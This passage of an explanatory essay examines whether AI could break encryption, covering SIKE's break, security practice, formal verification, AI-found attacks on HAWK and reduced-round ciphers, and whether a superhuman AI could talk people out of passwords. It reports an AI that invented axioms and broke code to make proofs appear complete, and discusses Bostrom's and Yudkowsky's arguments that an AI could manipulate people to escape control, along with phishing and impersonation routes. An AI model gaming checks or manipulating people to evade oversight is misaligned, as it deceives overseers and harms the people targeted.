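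Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) describes the design as a pair of secret walks. Alice and Bob start at the same point in an enormous network, where each point is an elliptic curve and each link is a map between two curves. Each takes a random walk and publishes the end point but keeps the route secret. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's end point, and both arrive at the same place, which gives them a shared key. To make this work, they also have to publish some extra information about their walks.

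Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of the Catholic University of Leuven, used that extra information to recover Alice's route step by step. Decru had been trying to extend the design to another type of cryptography. The two then came across a 1997 theorem by the mathematician Ernst Kani and found an attack within a day or two. It broke the weakest version of SIKE in 62 minutes. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gives times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the stronger versions. The attack took less than five minutes on a single processor core to break a smaller version, which Microsoft had set as a $50,000 challenge.

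Kani's theorem was 14 years old when Jao and De Feo proposed their design, so someone could have noticed the weakness at once. Kristin Lauter, who helped develop this branch of cryptography and had worked on the kind of surfaces the attack uses, said "shame on me" for missing it. Very few people were in a position to notice it. In a report reproduced by StatNano (2022), the cryptographer Jonathan Katz guessed that fewer than 50 people in the world understood both the mathematics and the cryptography. According to Tom's Hardware's *Single-Core PC Breaks Post-Quantum Encryption Candidate Algorithm in One Hour*, he also noted that SIKE was the second scheme in six months to fail after reaching the third round of NIST's review.

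SIKE supports the argument about a superhuman mathematician better than RSA-129 does. The attack on SIKE required connecting two specialised fields, and an AI that knew the literature of both might have made that connection years earlier.

### Why AI might be good at cryptanalysis

AI companies improve their models' mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best when a computer can mark the answers. AI Frontiers argues that cryptanalysis is well suited to this training because a computer can check whether an attack has recovered the key.

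That is true of attacks that can be run in practice. Nobody can run an attack that takes 2^100 steps or needs a large quantum computer, so experts have to test it on small keys or check the reasoning. In August 2026 a paper claimed a fast quantum method for a lattice problem. Within the month, fprox reported in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* that the paper appeared to contain critical errors. A program that grades an AI's answers during training would have had trouble judging whether the method was correct.

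A model could practice on weakened ciphers, starting with a few rounds of AES and working up, or on factoring longer and longer numbers. Anthropic has already reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model found attacks on a simplified AES and on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. But the best method for small problems may not be the best for large ones. For example, the number field sieve is faster than the quadratic sieve only when the numbers are long enough. Training a model to factor short numbers quickly would do little to encourage it to discover the number field sieve, so the training would also have to reward methods whose running time grows slowly as problems get larger.

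AI could also add a lot of labour to a small field. The main online archive for cryptography research received about 2,300 papers in 2025. AI Frontiers infers from this that the field has only a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred working on any one branch of post-quantum cryptography. Even if AI models are less able than the best researchers, many copies could follow up tedious leads that people would leave alone. This would help most with attacking recent designs that few specialists have studied, as was the case with SIKE. It is less clear how much it would help with factoring, which people have studied far more and for much longer.

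### Objections and replies

Some cryptographers doubt that machine learning suits the task. Apon wrote in 2025 that learning algorithms "will not appreciably solve" Learning With Errors, because cryptographers design its random cases to defeat such methods. Sophie Schmieg, a cryptographer at Google, said that neural networks and Learning With Errors depend on very different notions of what makes two numbers close. She said she would be extremely surprised by a hidden connection between them, and that if one existed, larger lattices would probably restore security.

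These are good reasons to doubt that a neural network could learn to turn public keys into private ones. They apply less to an AI that does mathematics and writes an attack program, as Castryck and Decru did. Mike Ounsworth, another contributor to the discussion that Doge Protocol started, expected AI to speed up the discovery of better algorithms for factoring and lattices, but thought those algorithms would be bound by the limits in existing security proofs. Those proofs assume that the underlying problem is hard, so they don't limit how quickly someone could solve it.

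In TechRadar's *Is AI a threat to our current encryption standards?*, Andersen Cheng, the founder of a post-quantum security company, attributes a more sweeping claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Cheng says Hassabis suggested that AI on ordinary computers may be able to solve most of the problems that people thought would need a quantum computer, and cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

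Factoring is one of the best-known problems of this kind, but AlphaFold is weak evidence that ordinary computers could factor large numbers quickly. AlphaFold learned from proteins whose shapes scientists had already measured, and natural proteins share many patterns. Researchers can create as many solved factoring problems as they like to train an AI, but nobody knows of a comparable pattern that would reveal the factors of a large RSA public key.

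Even a perfect mathematician could find a fast algorithm only if one exists. Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare made this point in the same mailing-list discussion: some problems may have no solution much faster than the known ones, and then "even future AI won't make a difference".

The reply is that nobody knows whether the problems behind public-key encryption are like that. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that a fast factoring method existed was 20% before anyone looked for one. If people had a 50% chance of finding the method by now if one existed, their decades of failure lower the figure to about 11%. If the method would be so difficult to find that they had only a 10% chance, the figure falls only to about 18%. Human failure is therefore weak evidence against methods that only a superhuman mathematician could find. Years of failed searching by much more capable AIs would be a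 better reason for confidence.

People have been wrong before to trust a cipher because it had long resisted attack. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* reports that Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, called the Vigenère cipher "unbreakable" in 1868. By then, mathematicians had been trying to break it for more than three centuries, and a German officer had already succeeded.

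However, past failures do not show that every public-key system must fail. The attack on SIKE relied on extra information that Alice and Bob published, and most other systems publish nothing of the kind. AI Frontiers acknowledges that breaking one algorithm is much easier than proving that all of them are breakable, but says AI has "a real shot" at the harder task. Impagliazzo was less hopeful. Proving that the real world is Minicrypt would mean showing how to break every possible way for strangers to agree on a secret, and he could not see how anyone would begin. An attacker wouldn't need such a general result, because a fast method for breaking the few systems in widespread use would expose most of the world's traffic until people replaced those systems.

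Recent AI successes in pure mathematics are also weaker evidence than they may seem. AI Frontiers cites the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions by Anthropic's Claude Fable, and a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem that it credits to an unreleased OpenAI model. A mathematician can settle a conjecture by proving or disproving it, but a codebreaker succeeds only if a fast method exists. These results do suggest that AI can make progress where people have been stuck for decades, so AI makes it more likely that someone will find a shortcut if there is one. The same ability could instead lead to a proof that factoring is hard, which RSA's inventors did not have in 1977 and nobody has found since.

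## Why security professionals call no system unbreakable

Many people who build and test secure systems trust the mathematics of encryption but don't trust any system that relies on it. The encryption standard AES is a short procedure that experts have attacked for decades, while a bank's website is a huge amount of software running on machines that people set up and use. When professionals say that no system is unbreakable, they mean that someone can get at the protected data somehow, but they rarely expect it to happen by calculating the key.

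### Bypassed, not penetrated

The best-known statement of this view comes from Adi Shamir, the S in RSA. In his Turing Award lecture in June 2003, he showed a slide with three laws of security: no system is absolutely secure, halving your vulnerability means doubling what you spend, and "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated." Financial Cryptography's *Turing Lecture by Adi Shamir* (2004) reproduces the wording.

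*RSA founders give perspective on cryptography* (Kabay, 2004) reports that Shamir said he knew of no major security failure in which hackers had relied on heavy cryptanalysis, as they usually had much easier methods. He also predicted that AES would stay secure for the foreseeable future and that security outside cryptography would "remain a mess". He later told a conference that cryptography was becoming less important because attackers had penetrated even the most secure isolated systems (Internet News, *Crypto is Not the Be All and End All for Security #rsac*, 2013).

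Schneier reached the same view as a consultant. After writing a popular cryptography textbook, he was surprised to find that the weak points in his clients' systems were in the hardware, software, networks and people. In *Strong Cryptography Can't Protect a Weak System*, he compares cryptography to a spike in the ground in front of a fortress gate. Making the spike a mile tall achieves little because attackers can go over the wall on either side, so he would rather have a 20-foot fence along the whole wall.

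In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden gave outsiders a rare look at the secret abilities of one attacker, the US National Security Agency (NSA). After seeing many of the documents, Schneier (2013) wrote in *The NSA Is Breaking Most Encryption on the Internet* that the agency was breaking most online encryption "primarily by cheating, not by mathematics". Aaronson noted in *NSA*, citing the New York Times, that the agency still could not break some encryption.

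But Shamir's third law describes what attackers have found easiest, which can change. Gutmann (2014), in *Crypto Won't Save You*, reviewed ten years of failed attempts to secure products such as games consoles and smartphones with cryptography, and found that attackers had bypassed the cryptography because that was much easier than breaking it. An AI that made cryptanalysis easy enough could reverse that, and so could software with so few flaws that bypassing the cryptography became harder than attacking it.

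### Security as a cost

A useful claim about security specifies who the attacker is and what resources they have. For example, banks have used tamper-resistant devices to protect their keys even though a service engineer could disable a device's protection on one visit and extract the keys on the next. Banks accepted this risk because they kept the devices under observation. The same devices would be much less secure in a thief's workshop.

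Bits of security are a claim of this kind, since they measure how many steps an attacker needs. Schneier observed in June 2026 that each extra bit adds almost no work for the defender. Ten extra bits multiply the attacker's work by 1,024. By Shamir's second law, making a whole system 1,024 times less vulnerable would cost 1,024 times as much. His law is only a rule of thumb, but it shows why cryptography tends to be the strongest part of a system. The cryptographer Matt Blaze writes that almost no other part of computer security favours the defender in this way.

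Most other defences work by making an attack cost more than it is worth. Shamir's example was the postage stamp, which is a ridiculous security measure but good enough for millions of people. If an expert would charge $40,000 to find a way into a small company's computers, and a criminal could expect to make $15,000 from the break-in, the company is fairly safe. If an AI can do the same work for $1,000, the company is in danger even though its computers haven't changed.

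These costs already seem to be falling. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model found several vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for roughly $10,000. The model also took hours to write attack programs that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. Anthropic, which sells AI models, withheld most of the details because the flaws were not yet fixed, so outsiders could check only some of its claims.

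### Four ways around sound mathematics

Encrypted messages often carry an authentication tag, a short value computed from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag and compares the two to check whether anyone has altered the message. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RSSMAMA7 · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) describes a flaw in wolfSSL, a library of cryptographic code that other programs use. One function computed the new tag, wrote it over the expected one and reported success without comparing them. An attacker who controlled the network could therefore have altered messages without the receiving program detecting the change, although the cipher itself was sound.

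Claude Mythos Preview found this flaw and others in several major cryptographic libraries. According to Anthropic, some of them could let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt private communications. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) attributes these flaws to programmers' mistakes and distinguishes them from the weaknesses the model later found in the algorithms themselves. The company behind wolfSSL confirms that the model's findings led to eight publicly registered vulnerabilities and a corrected version of the library. The company was already spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with other AI models, which had not found these flaws.

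**Weak random numbers.** A long key gives no protection if an attacker can predict it. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes how a mistaken change to the OpenSSL library in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, made keys guessable. From 2006 to 2008, the altered software generated keys using only one varying input, the number that the computer assigns to each running program, which normally had at most 32,768 possible values. An RSA-2048 key made this way looked normal, but an attacker who knew the type of machine needed to try only about 2^15 candidates, instead of the 2^112 operations that factoring would take.

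**A side channel.** To decrypt or sign with RSA, a computer raises a number x to the power of the private key d and keeps the remainder after dividing by part of the public key. The simplest method reads d one binary digit at a time. It squares the running result for every digit after the first and, if the digit is 1, also multiplies by x. If d is 13, or 1101 in binary, the steps are:

| Digit of d | What the computer does | Result |
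|---|---|---|
| 1 | starts with x | x |
| 1 | squares, then multiplies by x | x^3 |
| 0 | squares | x^6 |
| 1 | squares, then multiplies by x | x^13 |

RSA can use a series of squarings and multiplications whose order depends on the private key, so anyone who can tell the two operations apart can read the key from the sequence. *How Cryptosystems Are Really Broken*, a set of lecture slides, shows that a PC makes recognisable sounds while creating RSA signatures, and that the power supply at its USB port varies while it decrypts. Careful programmers therefore make the computer follow the same steps whatever the key is.

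John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold the Soviet Union keys for American military ciphers from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. Gillogly and Syverson (1995), in *Notes on Crypto '95 invited talks by R. Morris and A. Shamir*, report that Robert Morris, recently retired from the NSA, drew a design rule from the case, which was to assume that any system would have a trusted insider like Walker who might betray it. One precaution he suggested was to stop using paper keys, which such insiders can sell.

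A thief doesn't always need a key or password. After a customer logs in, a website usually gives her browser a temporary code that keeps her logged in. A thief who copies that code with malicious software can often use her account until the session ends. Thieves can also trick people into giving them access.

### When nobody knows what the attacker can do

It is hard to say what a system is secure against if the attacker might be a superhuman AI. Designers can allow for more computing power by using longer keys, but they can't measure resistance to methods that nobody has thought of.

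Anyone can design a cipher that they cannot break themselves. This warning is now called Schneier's law, but Schneier notes in *Schneier's Law* that the idea is older. In 1864, the mathematician Charles Babbage observed that everyone who knew a little about deciphering seemed convinced they could invent an unbreakable cipher. *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (Schneier, 2015) gives a modern example from equipment for electricity grids. Researchers recovered the equipment's secret key with only four queries and about 2^25 simple operations, which an ordinary computer can do in a moment.

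The usual remedy is to have experts attack a system for years, but an AI could surpass those experts as much as they surpass an amateur. Schneier later extended his law from ciphers to whole security systems, where human review has a much worse record. The AI model Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that people had missed for 17 years. The flaw let an attacker take complete control of some servers over the internet. Nobody knows whether there is an undiscovered shortcut for breaking AES, but large programs almost certainly have undiscovered flaws.

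Anthropic suggests judging defences by whether they only make an attack tedious or impose a hard barrier. The first kind may become much weaker because an AI can work through tedious steps quickly. Hard barriers should hold up better, but the line between the two is not always clear. One of Anthropic's examples of a hard barrier is placing a program's contents at random locations in memory, but Mythos Preview sometimes got past it by finding a second flaw that revealed the locations.

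Schneier often says that security is a chain, only as strong as its weakest link. *The Weakest Link Fallacy* argues instead that engineers build good systems with spare protection, like an aeroplane that can keep flying after an engine fails. Mythos Preview's attacks on the core of Linux give some support to both views. The model found flaws that an attacker could reach over the network, but after several thousand scans it couldn't get past the layers of defence to exploit them. Starting with an ordinary user's access, it took full control of the machine in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws. Extra layers help, but engines usually fail by accident, whereas an attacker can look for flaws that work together.

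Shamir recommended in 1995 that designers prepare for a "mystery attack" by making sure they can restore security even when they have no idea what went wrong. His example was the smart card, which is vulnerable to attack but quick and cheap to replace. This preparation is useful against an attacker of unknown ability because it doesn't depend on predicting the method, though it can't recover secrets the attacker has already copied.

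### Keeping keys inside hardware

Some kinds of theft can be prevented altogether. A special chip can generate a private key and use it to sign messages without giving the key to the rest of the computer. Malicious software on the computer then can't copy the key, and an employee can't sell a copy of it.

The software may still be able to use the chip to sign things while it controls the computer. The chip can't verify that its owner approved a particular signature unless it has its own way to get her confirmation. A thief who takes the chip may also be able to extract the key by measuring the chip's power use or opening it up. Even so, an attacker who could once have copied the key and used it anywhere now needs continued access to the computer or the chip.

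### What a proof about software covers

Formal verification is the most ambitious way to address software flaws. Engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what a program should do, and use proof-checking software to confirm that the program meets it for every possible input. Testing can't do this because even a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, as many as AES-128 has keys.

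Bhargavan (2026) writes in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that most bugs in cryptographic libraries are memory errors, incorrect results or side channels. Verification can rule out memory errors and incorrect results in the code it covers, and some tools can rule out certain side channels. Bhargavan works for Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptographic software. HACL*, a verified library he helped create, has about 135,000 lines of generated code and has been in use since 2017, including in Firefox and Linux. Its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but most bug reports concerned a small amount of unverified code that connects the library to different machines.

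Verification has also done well against human attackers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried it on a helicopter called Little Bird. DARPA says that at the start of the project, a team of friendly hackers could take over the helicopter's systems remotely. According to WIRED's *Computer Scientists Close In on Perfect, Hack-Proof Code*, the hackers failed to break in after engineers installed verified software, even with six weeks and more access than real attackers could expect. DARPA was confident enough to repeat the test in flight with two pilots on board. An AI might find a route that the hackers missed, but it could not find one that the proof excludes unless one of the proof's assumptions was false.

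Those assumptions can be substantial. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware. Its developers have proved that it behaves as specified, which rules out many common programming errors. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says that faults may remain in the code that starts the machine, the handwritten low-level instructions and the code that manages some of its memory. The proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly.

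The specification can be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proof software checked. In the agents' version of FrodoKEM, a post-quantum encryption scheme, one function always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Every proof succeeded, and only a comparison with known correct answers for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

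Experts disagree about how much these gaps matter in practice. Bhargavan wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in the verified parts of libcrux, Cryspen's newer library. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a preprint last revised in June, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in verified specifications and proofs. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) also reports that a tool used to verify libcrux can change the meaning of code when translating it for the proof checker, so the proof may not apply to the program that people run.

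AI could make verification cheap enough to use on much more software. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes a system that completed the proofs for existing cryptographic code in 11.4 hours for $466.99. People first had to state what the code should do and supply a library of trusted facts. An earlier version reported finishing 97.1% of the proofs for another library, but an audit found that 11 of those proofs relied on axioms the AI had invented. Another five had broken other parts of the code. The researchers had only told the AI not to cheat, so they added automatic checks to enforce the rules.

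A failed proof can also reveal a bug. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), an AI agent could not complete a proof about part of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, because the code sometimes produced a few incorrect bytes. The agent drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix. Microsoft's developers had independently found the same bug by comparing the outputs of different versions of the program.

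## The argument that a superhuman persuader could obtain anyone's password

Some people argue that an AI far more persuasive than any human could get into anyone's account by talking the owner into giving up the password. "Breaking encryption" here means stealing a password or key without defeating the cipher itself.

### What supporters of the argument claim

According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that might be particularly important to an AI trying to take control of the world. Such an AI could use manipulation to escape human control, win support and get people to do what it wanted. It might not need to start with good social skills, because an AI with strong research skills could develop them.

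Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made a strong version of this claim in a dialogue he wrote in 2002. One speaker plans to keep a powerful AI on a sealed computer, where it can only exchange messages with its programmers. The other replies that "humans are not secure" and that a mind faster and better than ours "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". When the first speaker says he would refuse to release the AI, the other answers that it would make him want to. Yudkowsky claimed to have played the AI in role-plays of this kind and persuaded people to let it out, but he did not publish the transcripts.

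Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that a powerful AI could probably brainwash "many (most?) people" into any ideology or attitude if it could study and influence them over months or years.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky are writing about an AI escaping human control, and Amodei about a ruler who uses AI to keep a population loyal, not about passwords. A password might be easier to obtain than loyalty, because the person has to give in only once, for a few seconds. Changing her mind afterwards helps only if she changes the password before the attacker uses it. But banks and employers constantly warn people never to reveal a password, and few people get similar warnings about their political opinions.

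### Somebody, most people or anybody

The argument can mean any of three things, which require very different amounts of skill:

1. An AI can get a password from somebody in a large group.
2. An AI can get a password from most people, given enough time.
3. An AI can get a password from any person it chooses, even one who expects the attempt and has resolved to refuse.

Criminals already get passwords by sending phishing messages to thousands of people, and they need only a few to respond. Suppose that 1% of people would give up their password. The chance that all 500 employees of a company refuse is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one gives in is about 99%. An attacker who needs one particular employee's password has only a 1% chance.

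| Chance that each person gives in | One chosen person | At least one of 500 | At least one of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 99.3% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 39% | almost certain |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 4.9% | 99.3% |

An attacker whose messages are a tenth as convincing can make up for it by contacting ten times as many people. This helps only if the attacker can use anyone's password, for example because every employee's account offers a way into the company's network. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently. If the first employee to become suspicious warns the others, the attack is less likely to succeed than the table suggests.

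Trying one person 500 times can be much less effective than trying 500 people, because some people are easier to persuade than others. If every attempt had a separate 1% chance of success, 69 attempts would give the attacker an even chance. But if 1% of people give in to almost any request and the other 99% never do, 500 attempts on one chosen person have only a 1% chance of success. To succeed with most people, an AI would have to use its time with them to make them more willing, perhaps by winning their trust.

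Showing that an AI could get a password from everyone would be far harder than showing that it could get one from somebody, which takes only a single success. The claim about everyone would be false if even one person could hold out against the best possible persuader. Nobody can test this yet, because no such persuader exists.

### How a persuader might get a password

An AI could impersonate someone the victim trusts, such as her bank or a colleague. If the impersonation were convincing, she would have no reason to think that sharing her password was against her interests, so the AI wouldn't need an extraordinary argument to get it.

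It could also become someone she trusts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. An AI that had talked to her every day for a year would know what worried her and whom she relied on, and a request from it might seem ordinary.

Threats and bribes work differently from deception, because the victim knows what she is doing and decides that it is worth it. John Walker, for example, knowingly sold American military keys for years. A very capable AI might be better than a human at working out what someone fears or what price she would accept, but it would still need money or a believable threat.

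The AI might not need to talk to her. If it knew a lot about her, it could infer which passwords she was likely to have chosen and try those first. Attackers already gain a lot from knowing people's habits in general, and knowing about a particular person could help them further, unless a computer had chosen her password at random.

### What else has to be true

Even a perfect persuader has to reach its target. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that communication platforms use authentication and verification to control who can contact whom, and that these checks will probably become stricter as AI improves. The people in their experiments had also signed up for paid studies and had conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas a busy stranger might delete the first message.

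The target also has to know the secret. Someone who uses a password manager may not know most of her passwords, though she knows the one that opens the manager. If she logs in with a passkey, a credential that stays on her device, she has no password to reveal.

Finally, the password alone has to be enough to get in. If the bank also requires the customer's phone, an attacker who has only her password must persuade her to do something more.

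Suppose, for illustration, that each of these conditions has an 80% chance of being true for any given person, independently of the others. All three would then be true for only about half of people (0.8^3 = 0.51), so an AI that could talk anyone into anything would still fail to get into about half of their accounts. An attacker could move on to someone for whom all three are true, unless they wanted one particular account.

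### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

The argument also assumes that persuasion keeps improving with intelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think that some tasks involve a lot of error that no amount of skill can remove, and that trained people are already close to the limit at persuasion. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

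They also argue that the usual tests of persuasion are little guide to this, because subjects sacrifice almost nothing by giving in. In one study they discuss, some tests only measured whether people believed a claim, while others measured whether they could be persuaded to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. Giving a stranger the password to a bank account is a much bigger sacrifice.

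However, Narayanan and Kapoor admit it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. Patience could matter a great deal in obtaining passwords, because a tireless AI could keep up friendly correspondence with a million people at once, even if it were no more charming than a good human fraudster.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that people may mistake a human limit for an absolute one. Its example is predicting the shapes of proteins, where human accuracy levelled off at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is a fair warning against assuming that the best humans are close to perfect. But each protein had a shape that scientists could measure, so a right answer existed. There may be no sequence of words that would make a particular person reveal her password, just as there may be no fast way to factor large numbers.

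The reply also mentions suicides that people have linked to conversations with chatbots, and a man whom a chatbot may have encouraged in a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. It is hard to know how much the chatbots contributed. If they did contribute, the cases would show that AI can help lead some people to act disastrously against their own interests. But hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and a few cases among so many are weak evidence that an AI could do the same to a specific person it had chosen.

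There is a mathematical reason to think that human persuaders overlook messages that would work. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) describes a speaker who knows a set of facts and chooses which ones to mention. The listener adjusts her belief in some claim to fit the facts she hears, and the speaker wants to push that belief above a certain level. Each fact can change the significance of all the others, so the speaker can't judge them one at a time. Twenty facts allow about a million selections, and 100 allow about 10^30.

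Wojtowicz proves that deciding whether any selection will succeed is NP-complete, so a working selection may be very hard to find even though it is quick to check. Encryption uses a similar imbalance to protect people, but here it helps the persuader. An AI with enough computing power might find a message that no human would have thought of, and the listener would easily accept it once she heard it.

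The same result suggests that the search can become impossibly long even for an AI, since in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of facts. That may not be much protection, because many cases are easier. A more serious limitation is that the listener in the model takes each fact at face value and never asks why the speaker chose to mention it. Someone who wonders why a stranger wants her password is much harder to persuade, and for some listeners no selection of facts will work.

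*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) notes that influential theories of communication suggest "hard psychological limits to human persuadability". It also predicts that near-term improvements will come less from larger models than from training and instructions that help models use information. If so, a more capable AI would not necessarily be more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters on political questions, but its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

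The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted fairly well how far opinions moved, but each additional claim had less effect than the one before. The limits cut the AI's claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation and reduced its effect on opinions by about 4 percentage points. If the pattern held above 37 claims, the AI would need more than 110 to gain another 4 points, and few people would read that many.

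These diminishing returns are evidence against the idea that AI's power to persuade people will keep growing. Presenting many facts also probably wouldn't help much in getting a password, since the victim isn't weighing evidence about public policy. But the experiments used current AI models in short conversations between strangers, so they can't show what a far more intelligent system could do, or what it could do after a year of friendship.

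### Whether refusing to talk is enough

The doubter in Yudkowsky's dialogue says he "can always just say no". Another sceptic, whom Yudkowsky quotes in *Shut up and do the impossible*, boasted of being able to type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages.

An AI can't persuade someone who has stopped reading what it writes, which is a good reply to the claim that it could persuade anybody. Someone who keeps reading can still protect herself by never telling anyone her password for any reason. If she judged each request on its merits, she might meet an argument she couldn't answer, but with a fixed rule she doesn't have to answer it. She loses little by following the rule, because a bank has no good reason to ask for her password.

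Yudkowsky answers that a sufficiently capable AI would change what she wanted, including whether she wanted to keep the rule. He doesn't explain how it would do this to someone who wasn't listening.

A more convincing answer is that she may not realise there is anything to refuse. She can't ignore every message from her bank, her employer and her family, and an AI could pose as any of them. She also has to type her password to log in, so a fake login page can capture it without her having to break her rule. People are poor at noticing deception in conversation, too. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether the listener thought the persuader had lied.

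The AI could also approach someone else who can open the account, such as an assistant who knows the password or a support worker who can reset it. Only one of these people has to give in. Suppose the owner never would, but ten other people could let the attacker in, and each has a 1% chance of doing so. The attacker's chance of success is then nearly 10%. With 100 such people, as there might be at a large company's help desk, it is about 63%.

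## What AI systems have broken so far

*AICrypto* (2025) tested 17 leading AI models. The best of them matched human experts at recalling facts and exploiting simple flaws, but struggled with the deep mathematics and long planning that harder attacks require. By the summer of 2026, models were finding attacks that nobody had published.

"Breaking" here means defeating a cryptographic algorithm itself, either at full strength or in a version that researchers weakened for study. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using AI to do this. The older approach is to train a neural network on encrypted data, as Calderon and colleagues did. In the newer approach, researchers give a language model an algorithm's design, and the model reasons about it and writes an attack program, much as a human cryptanalyst would. All the results below came from the newer approach.

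| Target | In use? | Best attack before | Attack found with AI | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, the smallest version of a proposed signature scheme | No | 2^64 steps | 2^38 steps | HAWK's designers and others; the code is public |
| AES-128 with 7 of its 10 rounds | Only the full cipher | About 2^97 to 2^99 steps | 2^89 steps | Anthropic, which consulted academics |
| LEA with 13 of its 24 rounds | Only the full cipher | 2^86 steps | Under an hour on a desktop computer | Anthropic, by running it |
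| Serpent-128 with 6 of its 32 rounds | Only the full cipher | 2^90 decryptions | Practical; details unpublished | Anthropic |
| SpoC and KINDI, unsuccessful NIST candidates | No | No practical attack known | Practical at full strength | An automatic test |
| Five McEliece challenge keys | No | Unsolved | Minutes to hours | The contest's official scripts |

### The hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a post-quantum digital signature scheme that ten researchers submitted to NIST. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) calls it experimental, and nobody relied on it to protect real data. But it had passed two rounds of expert review, and in May 2026 NIST advanced it to the third round as the only lattice scheme among nine candidates.

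HAWK's private key is a set of arrows that generate a lattice, and the public key gives only their lengths and the angles between them. In a two-dimensional example, the private arrows might be (2, 1) and (1, 1). The public key would then give their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and the number 3, which comes from multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. An attacker who finds any two arrows with whole-number coordinates that fit these three values can forge signatures. Trial and error is enough to find them in two dimensions, but not in the 512 dimensions that HAWK-256 uses.

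The usual attack repeatedly searches smaller lattices for their shortest arrow. Each extra dimension multiplies the computation for a search by about 1.22, so the number of dimensions largely determines how much computation the attack needs. HAWK's designers calculated that attacking HAWK-256 would require searching in 211 dimensions.

To keep keys small, HAWK builds its arrows from polynomials in x and applies the rule that x^256 = −1. Replacing x with −x reverses the sign of every odd power but leaves the rule intact, because 256 is even. Claude Mythos Preview found a way to exploit this symmetry, which Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, set out in full:

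1. Replacing x with −x throughout the private key gives a second version of the key. Some matrix V converts the original into the second version. An attacker who doesn't have the private key can't calculate V directly.
2. V must satisfy a set of linear equations, and anyone can compute their coefficients from the public key. The whole-number solutions form a new lattice with 256 dimensions instead of 512, and V is one of its shortest arrows.
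3. An adapted version of an existing method finds those shortest arrows by searching in at most 129 dimensions.
4. V reveals a symmetry of the original lattice, and another existing method uses the symmetry to compute a working private key.

Going from 211 dimensions to 129 reduces the number of steps from 2^62 to 2^38, by the paper's estimate. (Anthropic's announcement gives the earlier number as 2^64.) Straznickas and Weis recovered the private keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, each in a few hours on one 96-core server.

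HAWK-256 is a challenge size that its designers published for people to attack. The sizes they proposed for real use are larger and still impractical to break. The attack lowers the estimated number of logic operations needed to break HAWK-512 from 2^150 to 2^108, and HAWK-1024 from 2^288 to 2^182. At 10^21 operations a second, 2^108 would still take about 10,000 years. The number of operations still grows exponentially with key size, so longer keys would restore the lost security.

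### Who did the work on HAWK

According to Anthropic, finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices it charges customers. The Anthropic researcher who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and his advice mostly concerned project management, such as how the model should keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, reading the literature and running experiments. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, and another then made it work. Straznickas and Weis say that most of the mathematical discoveries were AI-assisted and that the human authors mainly directed, organised and verified the work.

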